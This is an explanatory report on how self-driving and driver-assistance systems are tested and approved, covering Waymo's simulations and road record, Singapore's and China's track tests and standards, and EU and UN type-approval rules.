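The track tests in the second row are the main physical check on the simulations in the first. Before each launch, a crew repeats about 70 cases on a track with the same software. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the ADS keeps driving even if the car is about to hit the dummy. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

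This check is sensible but small. Even if Waymo had drawn the 70 cases at random and the simulator and the track had agreed in all of them, the formula for clean runs would show with 95% confidence only that they disagree in fewer than 4.2% of cases, which could still be more than 500 of the 13,000. Comparing totals can also hide errors, because a false collision in the simulator cancels out a missed one. The crew can use only targets that are safe to hit, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, so the check probably reveals less about conflicts with vehicles.

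Waymo has since published a new reference model, ReD. Walford reported in June 2026 that the company developed it with researchers at TU Delft. ReD simulates the driver's whole decision, including uncertainty about what others will do and the choice of evasive action. Unlike NIEON, it can also represent a driver who slows down before a conflict begins. Waymo offers the research code under a non-commercial academic licence, so other researchers can test the benchmark itself, but the code doesn't show how any particular release scored against it.

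### Why rating tests did not fit

Waymo has also run its car through track tests designed for driver assistance. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes runs of Euro NCAP and NHTSA procedures, most of which did not work as written. In the test where a child runs out from behind parked cars, the Waymo car detected the dummy before it was hidden and slowed down early. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further along. Tests of automatic emergency braking are designed for a car that holds a steady speed, which a cautious automated driving system will not do.

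The crew therefore made the test harder. They parked two more vehicles in front of the dummy, blocked the view underneath them, and covered every sign on the track. They also deleted a stop sign and one arm of the junction from the car's digital map. For cut-ins, they reduced the gap from 7.5 metres to 3. The car touched nothing in any run, including those with the child and cyclist dummies at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It did as well in a few night tests as in daylight, mainly because its laser scanners do not need daylight. Many AEB systems have struggled in the dark.

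Schnelle and colleagues concluded that such tests are "far from sufficient" for judging an ADS and recommended Waymo's approach of large-scale simulation and road testing instead. That conclusion favors the company, but their practical objections are good. An ADS depends on its map, and whoever maps a test track can make the test easier, on purpose or by accident. The robotic platform carrying the dummy car could not repeatedly brake harder than 0.5 g, and none of the tests with dummy cars carried a high probability of severe injury. An outside tester would need to control the map and have better equipment.

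### From test results to driverless rides

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes collision avoidance testing as one of several programmes, along with others such as hazard analysis, hardware tests, and simulated deployments, in which new software drives through recordings of earlier trips. Waymo's managers weigh all the results when they decide whether to start or expand a service, so passing the collision avoidance tests is not enough by itself to put a car on the road.

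Waymo's staff use judgement even when the pass mark is a number. In one release, the ADS had more simulated collisions than the previous version in a group of cases where pedestrians crossed in front of it. Staff found that the new version braked early and hard, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The results for these cases still met the pass mark, so the staff made no changes. Their reasoning seems sound, but they were checking their own company's product.

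Waymo published its method partly so that outsiders could read it and argue with it (Waymo, 2022), but they cannot repeat the test. Kusano and colleagues do not report how many collisions the ADS or the reference model had in any group, or which response times Waymo chose, so readers cannot tell a narrow pass from an easy one. Waymo has also been guarded about the track. On a press tour of Castle that Consumer Reports joined, staff took reporters' phones before letting them into the cars, and the reporters agreed not to reveal the site's coordinates.

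Waymo has a commercial reason for some of this secrecy, since a full list of test cases would help competitors. But it could publish collision counts for its 35 groups without releasing the cases. It could also let an independent team like Mcity's choose a sample of cases to run, or let an authority watch the tests, as European rules provide.

### 271 million miles

The road record is much easier to check. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had driven 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions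 that the results depend on the method.

These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance cannot explain a gap between numbers this large. The weak point is the human benchmark, which has to represent the same kinds of streets and crashes. But if Waymo had overstated the human rate by 50%, its cars would still have had 73% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars would lose their advantage only if the benchmark were more than five times the true human rate.

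The insurers' institute IIHS independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that IIHS also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

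According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS could do this only because Waymo chooses to publish its driverless mileage, which no other major robotaxi company does. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. The researchers also discarded about a quarter of the reported automated-vehicle crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes.

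Waymo has still driven too few miles to say much about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo also changed its software during that time, so the record covers a series of versions, not just the one now on the road.

A good record on the road is evidence that Waymo's whole process works, but it cannot show how much the track tests contributed. With results for each group, researchers could check whether the ADS beat the reference model by the most in the types of conflict where Waymo's cars most clearly outperform human drivers on the road.

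### The closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to get past police holding back traffic. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It was the second such pause of the year.

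Driving into a work zone without hitting anything does not count as a crash, so Waymo's cars could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still endanger road crews.

Waymo's 2022 collision avoidance method would probably have missed the fault too. It did not cover freeways, and it scored only contact and likely injury, so a car that drove between the cones without touching anything would have passed. Waymo also designed the method to spend little effort on situations that are easy for its reference driver, an attentive human, such as avoiding a closed lane. It relies on its other programmes for those, and it may have changed the method since.

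A staged test could have caught the failure if a crew had built the right closure. Cones, barrels, warning signs and a parked work truck are cheap, hired drivers could play the police, and the car passes if it stays out. There is no public record of which closures Waymo had staged, so outsiders cannot tell whether it never tested this kind or tested it and the car passed.

The number of test runs needed to find a fault depends on the fault. If the ADS misreads every closure with a certain arrangement of cones, one run with that arrangement will expose the problem. If it fails at random in one closure out of 1,000, 30 staged runs have a 97% chance of missing the problem, while a fleet that passes 500 closures a day would drive into one every other day on average. Repeated incursions in a short time suggest a fault tied to particular layouts. Such layouts are hard to guess in advance, though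 easy to reproduce once known, much like the driveway exits missing from Waymo's database in 2022.

The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both the company's driverless testing permit and its permit to carry passengers. Waymo therefore cannot show that a fix works on a California freeway with nobody at the wheel, but it could recreate the closures on its Arizona freeway course and invite the DMV to choose the layouts and watch.

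## Singapore and China: track tests before a permit for public roads

In Singapore and China, a company's self-driving vehicle must pass a test on a closed track before the company can try it on public roads. Unlike at Waymo, the authorities decide what the vehicle must do to pass, and someone other than the company judges it. A pass lets the company start road trials with a person ready to intervene, but not sell the vehicle or run it unsupervised.

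### A driving test on two hectares

Singapore's track belongs to CETRAN, a testing and research centre that the government and Nanyang Technological University set up in August 2016. The circuit opened in November 2017 and covers two hectares, less than a twentieth of the area of the Pingshan ground. It reproduces typical Singaporean road layouts, equipment and traffic rules. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates the roads, developed the assessments with CETRAN and took advice from the Traffic Police, according to LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles*. According to Smart Nation Singapore's *CETRAN*, the university runs the circuit and evaluates the vehicles. LTA then decides whether to allow a trial.

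In the first test, Milestone 1, the vehicle must handle basic manoeuvres and stop safely when it detects an obstacle, according to LTA's *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (2018). LTA's public descriptions do not state a number of runs or a pass mark, so outsiders cannot work out how reliable a pass shows the vehicle to be.

LTA compares the test to the circuit that learner drivers complete for a licence. The comparison is useful, but it overstates what a pass shows about software. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner will recognise the next one, whatever that person is wearing. The braking tests with reflective clothing showed that this assumption is not safe for software.

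A simple test is reasonable because a vehicle that passes may run only in an approved area, with a safety operator on board, third-party insurance and a data recorder. LTA said in 2018 that it also monitored vehicles on public roads in real time. By early 2022, more than 40 driverless taxis, shuttles, buses and road sweepers had qualified for the roads, according to The Star's *Over 50 driverless vehicles approved for trials on S'pore's roads* (2022).

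### From the circuit to an empty driver's seat

Later stages rely less on the circuit:

| Stage | What the company must get through | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone 1 | Basic manoeuvres on the circuit | Run trials on approved roads with an operator on board |
| Milestone 2 | Document review, simulation, advanced manoeuvres on the circuit, and a road test | Run trials in heavy traffic or at complex junctions, still with an operator |
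| Driverless deployment | Milestone 1, a demonstration on the site, document review, a check of remote operations, and a long assessment on the actual route | Run the service with no operator on board |

LTA originally planned a Milestone 3 test for removing the operator. The test appears in slides that Chin Kian Keong presented in 2019 and in later slides by Niels de Boer, but not in LTA's current description. The last step is now the Deployment Readiness Assessment, in which the vehicle drives its approved route for a set period with an operator on board to intervene. This is probably a better test of readiness, since a two-hectare site can reproduce little of a town's traffic.

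To reach this step, a company with a new vehicle must pass both milestones, build up a good record and present a realistic plan for a service. A company whose vehicle already has a strong record elsewhere, in similar services with several vehicles over at least a year, can go straight from Milestone 1 to the checks for driverless deployment.

The shortcut saves an experienced company a lot of work, but a foreign record does not fully apply in Singapore. A vehicle with a year of service in Guangzhou, for example, has driven on the right, while traffic in Singapore keeps left, so its software has to handle turns across traffic, roundabouts and lane choice the other way round. LTA has a chance to find such faults both on the circuit and in the assessment on the route.

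### The Punggol shuttles

Punggol, a housing district in north-east Singapore, has three autonomous shuttle routes. The ride-hailing company Grab runs two with vehicles from WeRide, and the transport group ComfortDelGro runs one with vehicles from Pony.ai, both Chinese suppliers. LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* cites the suppliers' "proven track record" abroad, which the shorter path requires.

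Grab began testing on Punggol's roads in mid-October 2025, and LTA later cleared all 11 of its vehicles for testing there, TechNode Global reported. ComfortDelGro's first batch passed Milestone 1 at CETRAN that December, and LTA then let the company begin trials on public roads. Grab started carrying invited residents on January 12, 2026. By early March its shuttles had driven more than 25,000 km and carried about 740 people, according to Mothership (2026). Grab's rides opened to the public on April 1, and ComfortDelGro began invitation-only rides on April 7.

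Operators remained in the vehicles after they passed the track test and opened to the public. Land Transport Guru's *Punggol Autonomous Shuttle Services* describes a plan to keep safety operators on board at all times, even in the commercial service.

The road mileage is small. If the shuttles had driven all 25,000 km without a crash, that would establish with 95% confidence only that they crash less than about 190 times per million miles, a limit nearly 100 times the human rate. The mileage is better evidence of how they handle a particular route. On a 10 km loop, 25,000 km is 2,500 round trips. If a shuttle got through a particular junction 2,500 times without trouble, its failure rate there would be below about 1 in 830, with the same confidence. Grab has split its driving between two routes, so it has made fewer trips on each and the actual limit is higher. The number of operator takeovers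 would be more informative, but it does not seem to be public.

LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026) reports more than 11,500 riders by July 12 and that 99% of about 900 people surveyed felt safe. Feeling safe affects whether people will use the service, but riders with an operator beside them are poor judges of how the vehicle would perform without one. LTA also found that fixed routes and pick-up points could not fully meet residents' needs. If the shuttles begin to drive more varied routes, thousands of trips around the same loop will be weaker evidence of how they handle the roads they use.

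### China's test before the plates

In April 2018, China's ministries of industry, public security and transport issued the first national rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads. By the time they proposed a revision, cities had issued more than 400 test plates and companies had driven over 2 million km, according to the ministries' explanation of the draft. The revised rules followed in 2021, and local rules are still based on them. Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）* (2026), for example, names them as its basis.

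The process works like this:

1. The company tests its vehicle at a closed site. The consultation draft of the 2021 rules defines this as a fixed area with physical boundaries and the roads and equipment that the tests need.
2. A third-party test body, recognised by national or local authorities, checks the automated functions there.
3. The company applies to the city. If the city accepts the application, the traffic police issue temporary plates, and testing may begin on designated roads.
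4. After road testing, the company can apply to carry people or goods as a demonstration. Xiamen's draft adds a further stage for operating a transport service.

Cities set the details of the closed test. The test list in Shantou's draft rules has eight items that apply to every vehicle:

- traffic lights, signs and road markings
- road structures and obstacles
- pedestrians and cyclists, both crossing the road and moving along it
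- surrounding vehicles that speed up, slow down, cut in, move out of the lane or stand still
- a human taking over the driving
- reducing risk and reaching a safe state when something goes wrong
- emergency avoidance, with the automated system on and off
- positioning

The test body must also check anything else the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) depends on, such as radio links to other vehicles and to roadside equipment.

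This list is broader than the one for automatic emergency braking in the United States, because the vehicle does all the driving. The human's ability to take over matters especially in a trial, since safety in the first months on the road depends on it. But a list of topics does not specify how hard each test is, so "pedestrians" could mean one run with a dummy at noon or fifty runs in different light. Beijing's draft specification for closed test sites covers much the same subjects and adds tests for vehicles without a driver, but its methods for night and bad weather are in an annex marked as informative.

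The 2021 rules were also meant to let results on the common items count in other cities. This saves companies money, and repeating the same cut-in test on a second track with the same software would reveal little new. Recognition has been slow enough that Shenzhen's draft rules include support for it even between the city's own districts. Some local tests are still worth keeping. Chongqing is built on steep hills, and its new law, in force since November 1, 2026, specifically covers testing on mountain roads, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative.

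The same guide reports that Shanghai's October 2026 measures for supervising road trials call for one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or up to three vehicles per officer with approval. If a driverless test vehicle gets stuck, staff must set out to reach it within 15 minutes. After certain serious crashes, the company must suspend testing immediately.

### Thirty-six cars and a wild boar

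Millions of Chinese cars already had driver assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver is supposed to keep watching. The rules for road trials did not cover these systems. In July 2025 Dongchedi, the car-information arm of the internet company ByteDance, tested how they handle emergencies. It closed a section of real motorway for several days and drove 36 models into staged hazards, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025).

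Driving Enthusiast lists six motorway scenes:

1. The car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle.
2. Cones mark off a construction zone.
3. An obstruction partly blocks the lane at night.
4. A car stands across the road.
5. Another car suddenly cuts in.
6. A dummy wild boar runs out.

The cars travelled at around 120 km/h, according to Visor.

Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six scenes. The Model 3 hit the boar, and the Model X drove into the construction site. No other car passed more than three. Testing 36 cars in six scenes would take 216 runs, which Electrek's headline wrongly gave as the number of crashes. If all of them took place, the two Teslas passed ten and the other 34 cars at most 102, so at least 104 runs (48%) failed. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts only 183 motorway runs, which would lower the minimum failure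 rate to 39%.

Dongchedi then tested 26 cars in nine scenarios on city streets, for a total of 234 runs (Davidson, 2025, *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*). Eleven cars (42%) hit child dummies. Six failed to turn left at a roundabout and kept circling, Electrek reported, and many cars that hit something kept driving until a human stopped them.

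The results caused a public row, and the test design was open to dispute. Each car apparently faced each scene once. On a real motorway, with people driving the other vehicles, the gap and timing will differ from run to run, and a car that met a slightly later cut-in had a harder test than its rival. The scenes also came from a media company that wanted a good film. A buyer might not learn much about an ordinary commute from a dramatic scene such as meeting a boar at 120 km/h.

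If all 36 cars were equally good, with a 40% chance of passing each scene, one or two would score five out of six by luck, so a single car with five would prove little. But about five more would score four, and none did. Tesla's lead therefore looks real, though a difference of one scene between two other cars means almost nothing.

According to iChongqing, Peng Baolin of GAC Toyota said that one of the company's models had passed seven of the nine urban scenes, "a 78% success rate", and that even the most advanced systems are only driver assistance. At 95% confidence, seven passes out of nine is consistent with a true success rate as low as 45% in scenes of that kind. Shao Mingfeng of Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the test had exposed weaknesses across the industry, such as in recognising unusual obstacles, and called for mandatory national standards.

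According to iChongqing, the state broadcaster CCTV first presented the test as a joint project with Dongchedi and later edited its post to remove mention of the partnership. The test had no legal force, so a car could fail every scene and stay on sale.

### One run per scene

Two months later the industry ministry published a draft of the mandatory standard that Voyah's manager had asked for. Several of its track tests resemble Dongchedi's, perhaps only because both drew on the same well-known kinds of crash. The ministry's *Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system* (2025) sets them out with numbers. These are some of the tests for the most capable class of system, which can follow a navigation route:

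| Scene | Set-up for a car | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Other car is 50 km/h slower and finishes its lane change 1.5 seconds from impact | No collision |
| Car ahead moves away | It starts to leave the lane 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary car | No collision |
| Overturned car | Lies across the lane with its roof facing the approaching car | No collision |
| Roadworks | A row of cones closes the lane | No collision |
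| Cardboard box | A 50 cm cube in the middle of the lane | No collision, or impact at a safe speed |
| Roundabout | Another car comes round at 15 km/h | No collision |

In most of these tests, the car approaches at the highest speed the driver can set. The system must stay switched on throughout, so it cannot pass by handing control to the driver. If the system can operate at night, the crew repeats the first five scenes in the dark.

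The cut-in test is demanding. At a speed difference of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 1.5 seconds leaves a gap of about 21 metres. A car that waited until the lane change was complete would need to brake at 4.6 m/s², in the high-risk band on Mcity's scale. The lane change takes 3 seconds, so a system that reacts to the first sideways movement can brake much more gently.

The draft also includes tests at the limits of the ODD. If the maker declares that its system can handle rain of 10 to 14.9 mm an hour, testers drive the car into an artificial downpour of about 20 mm an hour and record whether the system tells the driver to take control. Dongchedi ran no comparable test. A closed site suits this kind of test because testers can produce the same rain on demand.

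The crew performs each test once. One clean run is weak evidence about one scene, but a system is less likely to pass the whole set by luck. A system that succeeds 90% of the time in each of 20 scenes has a 12% chance of passing them all at the first attempt. At 99% per scene, the chance is 82%. The draft can therefore screen out weak systems, provided that makers cannot keep trying until they pass. It still cannot distinguish a system that fails in one cut-in out of 100 from one that fails in one out of 10,000.

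NHTSA can repeat its emergency braking tests only once a car is on sale, while the Chinese tests take place before a car goes on sale. In addition to the track tests, Chinese testers drive the car on public roads and review the maker's documents, including evidence that any simulations are credible.

Because these systems need an attentive driver, the draft also includes tests of driver monitoring. A driver who closes their eyes must get a warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one within 3 more, and an order to take control within another 5. If the driver still does not respond after 10 more seconds, the car must start bringing itself to a stop. These limits total 23 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h covers nearly 770 metres. At least three people take each of the main monitoring tests. They may not wear glasses, hats or masks, or have noticeable facial hair, so a camera that fails when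 the driver wears sunglasses could still pass.

The final standard, GB 47955-2026, was ready by July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). Some of its numbers may differ from the draft's. The draft builds on UN rules for driver assistance but differs from them in areas including test scenes and pass criteria, according to SESEC. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance.

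### A safety file for cars that drive themselves

On July 30, 2026, China issued its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026. It covers Level 3, where a person must take over when the system issues an alert, and Level 4, where the system can reach a safe state without help. A system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risk.

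No set of track scenes could establish that alone, so under the standard inspectors also examine how the company manages safety and review its safety file, which is a kind of safety case, before running confirmatory tests. Yin and Gong (2026), in *安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛*, describe this as the end of a contest to drive the most test kilometres. Mileage is now only supporting evidence, and the maker must explain how its system stays safe, where it works and what it does in situations it cannot handle.

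China told the UN vehicle forum in January 2026 that its rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Some of that detail is in separate national standards that third-party testers use for track, road and simulation tests.

China's legislature is considering a further test. Under a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, a maker seeking approval for an automated vehicle would have to show, at a qualified test institution, that it obeys traffic rules. The situation in late November 2026 was this:

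| Rule | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 road-test rules | Permission to test automated vehicles in public | In force |
| GB 47955-2026 | Driver assistance | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and 4 automated driving | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| Traffic-rules test standard | How to check that an automated vehicle obeys the rules | Draft, in consultation since September 3, 2026 |
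| Road Traffic Safety Law revision | Approval, liability and use of automated vehicles | Draft, not enacted |

### A permit to test and a product for sale

A weak system can be safe enough to test. Suppose an automated driving system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km, and a trained safety driver catches 99 out of 100. A test fleet that drives 50,000 km a year will make 50 mistakes a year, and its safety drivers will miss about one every two years. If 10,000 customers buy the same system and each lets it drive 10,000 km a year, it will make 100,000 dangerous mistakes a year, with no trained supervisor to catch them.

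Before issuing a test permit, an authority mainly has to know that the vehicle responds to obvious hazards, that the human can take over, and that officials can stop the trial. Officials can check the first two fairly well in a few days on a closed track. Before approving a product, the authority has to know how often the system fails across its whole operational design domain, what happens when a careless owner uses it, and whether the company will find and fix faults after the sale.

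China has kept the two decisions separate. The draft notice for its pilot scheme to approve automated vehicles built on earlier road trials and invited makers of vehicles ready for mass production. A vehicle had to gain product approval before it could operate, and then only in limited areas of the pilot cities. The scheme's guide sets requirements for the company as well as the car. The company must have a dedicated design organisation and specialist teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates, which a track test would not reveal.

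Singapore's driverless deployment falls between a permit and an approval. LTA assesses one vehicle and its remote operators on one route, and the result does not cover other routes or private buyers. This is much easier than a broader assessment because the vehicle can practise on the roads it will use.

The public may not notice the difference, and a company gains if they don't. When WeRide's two Punggol models cleared Singapore's assessment, Just Auto said this confirmed their "capability to autonomously navigate public roads safely". But LTA still wanted an operator in every shuttle. China's draft traffic law would at least bar makers from describing or advertising a system to buyers in ways that do not match the conditions they designed it for.

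## European and UN approval: track tests as one part of the evidence

Under European type approval, officials judge a finished driverless vehicle, not just its readiness for trials. They rely on a limited set of physical tests and much more evidence and argument from the maker. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that need no driver to take over, in three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking themselves. New United Nations rules, adopted in June 2026, rely even more on argument, and American car makers doubt that parts of them can work in the United States.

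### What the authority has to see

The EU assessment has five parts, covering the traffic scenarios the vehicle must handle, the maker's safety concept and management, the results of physical tests, the credibility of any simulation, and the maker's plans for reporting problems in service. Approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must run or watch at least the tests below, except any outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

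| Test | Where | What the crew must include |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Track | At least 5 minutes, with a vehicle swerving ahead and another close alongside |
| Lane changes | Track | Merging into an occupied lane, and vehicles approaching from behind |
| People and objects in the lane | Track | 14 situations, such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a cyclist at 15 km/h |
| Harmless objects | Track | No braking harder than 5 m/s² for something like a manhole lid or small branch |
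| Following | Track | The vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more |
| Cut-ins | Track | Cars, motorcycles and bicycles at various gaps and speeds |
| Obstacle behind a vehicle that moves away | Track | A stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian |
| Junctions and roundabouts | Road | Different rights of way, with and without traffic lights |
| Traffic rules | Road | Speed limits, officers' signals, crossings and roadworks |
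| Parking | Road | Slopes, tight spaces and another car taking the space |

The list also includes parking facilities, motorway entries, exits and toll stations, and the switch between manual and automated driving, but does not specify whether these are tested on the track or the road. The maker and the authority agree on a site that matches the ODD.

This division mostly makes sense, because collision tests need soft targets and junction tests need real traffic. Roadworks would arguably fit better on a track, where a crew could repeatedly set up layouts like the freeway closures that Waymo's cars drove into.

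Part of the safety check also needs a closed site. The crew deliberately creates faults, for example by sending false signals from one component to the rest of the system, and checks that the vehicle responds safely. Crews may change the automated driving system (ADS) or its map to make a test possible, as Waymo's crew did when it deleted a stop sign from the car's map. In Europe, they must document the change and show that it did not affect the result.

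### Following a vehicle that brakes hard

The following test works like this:

1. The authority chooses the speed, the type of vehicle ahead, its position in the lane and the curve of the road. It records these choices so that others can repeat the test.
2. The ADS follows the vehicle at a gap that it chooses itself.
3. The vehicle ahead brakes at an average of at least 6 m/s² until it stops.
4. The ADS must stop without touching it.

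In the US braking standard, the tester sets the gap, whereas this test covers the choice of gap as well as the braking.

If both vehicles are travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and brake at 6 m/s², the vehicle ahead stops in 23.1 metres. For emergency stops, the regulation's formula for cut-ins allows the ADS 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full force, which adds about as much distance as a 0.25-second delay. The ADS therefore needs 27.3 metres to stop, so it must start at least 4.2 metres behind to avoid a collision.

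If the vehicle ahead brakes at 9 m/s² instead, it stops in 15.4 metres, and the ADS needs a gap of 11.9 metres. An ADS that follows at 10 metres would pass at 6 m/s² and crash at 9 m/s². The regulation requires the ADS to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, but a test crew can meet the minimum test requirement with the lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s². If the authority does not ask for harder braking, the maker has to cover the harder stops with other evidence.

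Even the 6 m/s² (0.61 g) required by the EU test is hard to stage. The robotic platform in Waymo's tests could repeatedly reach only 0.5 g, which is too low for the EU test.

### How late a car may cut in

For cut-ins, the regulation has a numerical limit. The ADS must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle has moved 30 cm into its lane, the time to collision is longer than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

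Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking the ADS can use, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For most vehicles, β is 6 m/s². For a bus or shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers it is only 2.4 m/s², because harder braking could throw people to the floor. Multiplying the time by the speed difference gives the gap:

| Speed difference | Limit for most vehicles | Limit with standing or unbelted passengers |
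|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4.0 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13.1 m) | 2.47 s (27.5 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

At a speed difference of 20 km/h, a gap of 4 metres is medium risk on Mcity's scale. A gap of 3 metres is high risk, and the EU rule does not require the ADS to avoid a collision at that distance. The rule also requires avoidance only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Crews test cut-ins on both sides of the limit, including some that no vehicle could avoid.

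The limit applies in all weather. No vehicle on ordinary tyres can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a maker would have to exclude icy roads from the ODD or make the vehicle drive much more slowly on them.

The limits for pedestrians are stricter when the pedestrian is visible. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the ADS only has to reduce its speed by 20 km/h before impact, so a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could hit someone at 30 km/h and stay within the limit. The US braking standard for cars with human drivers allows no contact in a similar test with a child, at vehicle speeds up to 50 km/h. The EU regulation also requires an ADS to anticipate hidden pedestrians, which should make it slow down before anyone appears. It doesn't specify how much the ADS should slow down, so the authority has to judge.

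### Everything the crew did not test

The authority must vary the conditions enough to give "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation sets no number of runs. A single test with three types of vehicle ahead, six speeds, two road shapes, three positions in the lane and two patterns of driving would have 216 combinations. Running each once, at ten minutes a run, would take 36 hours.

The maker must therefore convince the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in every ODD condition that nobody tested, including weather. Much of this evidence comes from simulation, and the maker has to show that its simulator agrees with physical tests. Officials spot-check its argument and audit the company's safety management. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. A maker may replace the regulation's scenario limits if it documents its reasons and supports them with data from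 vehicles in service.

The maker also sets an overall safety target. As a guide, the Commission suggests no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need five and a half years to drive that many hours, so a new vehicle's approval has to rely on other evidence.

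This leaves much to each authority's judgement, so two authorities could ask for quite different tests. The European Commission (2025) has tried to narrow the differences with guidance on the tests that authorities conduct and on how to describe an ODD.

### Parking comes first

Since 2022, makers have sold driverless vehicles in the EU under a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission now thinks it can lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 24, 2026, added the technical requirements for this but left the general list of tests in Part 3 unchanged.

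A self-parking car may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and the allowances for late cut-ins and hidden pedestrians do not apply. It must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. This is realistic at such speeds because, with the same braking figures as before, a car stops from 30 km/h in about 8 metres and from 10 km/h in just over 1 metre.

The new tests suit parking garages. The crew places a small test object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. The car must stop for the object and drive on once the crew removes it. The crew also covers a sensor, cuts the radio link to the building, and puts down objects that are hard for sensors to detect, such as ones that barely contrast with the floor. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

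The maker specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the test object represents that road user. If a maker chose a standing child, the standard runs would not show whether the car stops for a toddler sitting on the floor. The authority can add tests, and it should probably do so here.

Parking is unusually well suited to closed tests. A crew can shut a real garage for a night and test the car on the ramps it will use, so the test conditions are close to real ones.

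### Two UN rules with one technical basis

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, works under two treaties, so it wrote two versions of its rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes UN Regulation No. 185 as the version for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Participating countries recognise one another's approvals. The other version, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put the GTR into national law.

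Both also cover systems that may ask a driver to take over, which the EU regulation does not. The ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The maker uses a safety case, based on simulation, track tests and road tests, to show that it does. The maker must also run a safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and handling hazards from design until the vehicles leave service. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must monitor them and report serious events to the authorities.

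The dates of the European and UN rules are easy to confuse, partly because news reports treated the June vote as the end of the process:

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022 |
| EU Regulation 2026/481 | In force since March 24, 2026 |
| GTR No. 26 | Established June 24, 2026, but needs national rules to take effect |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Expected to enter into force around January 30, 2027 |
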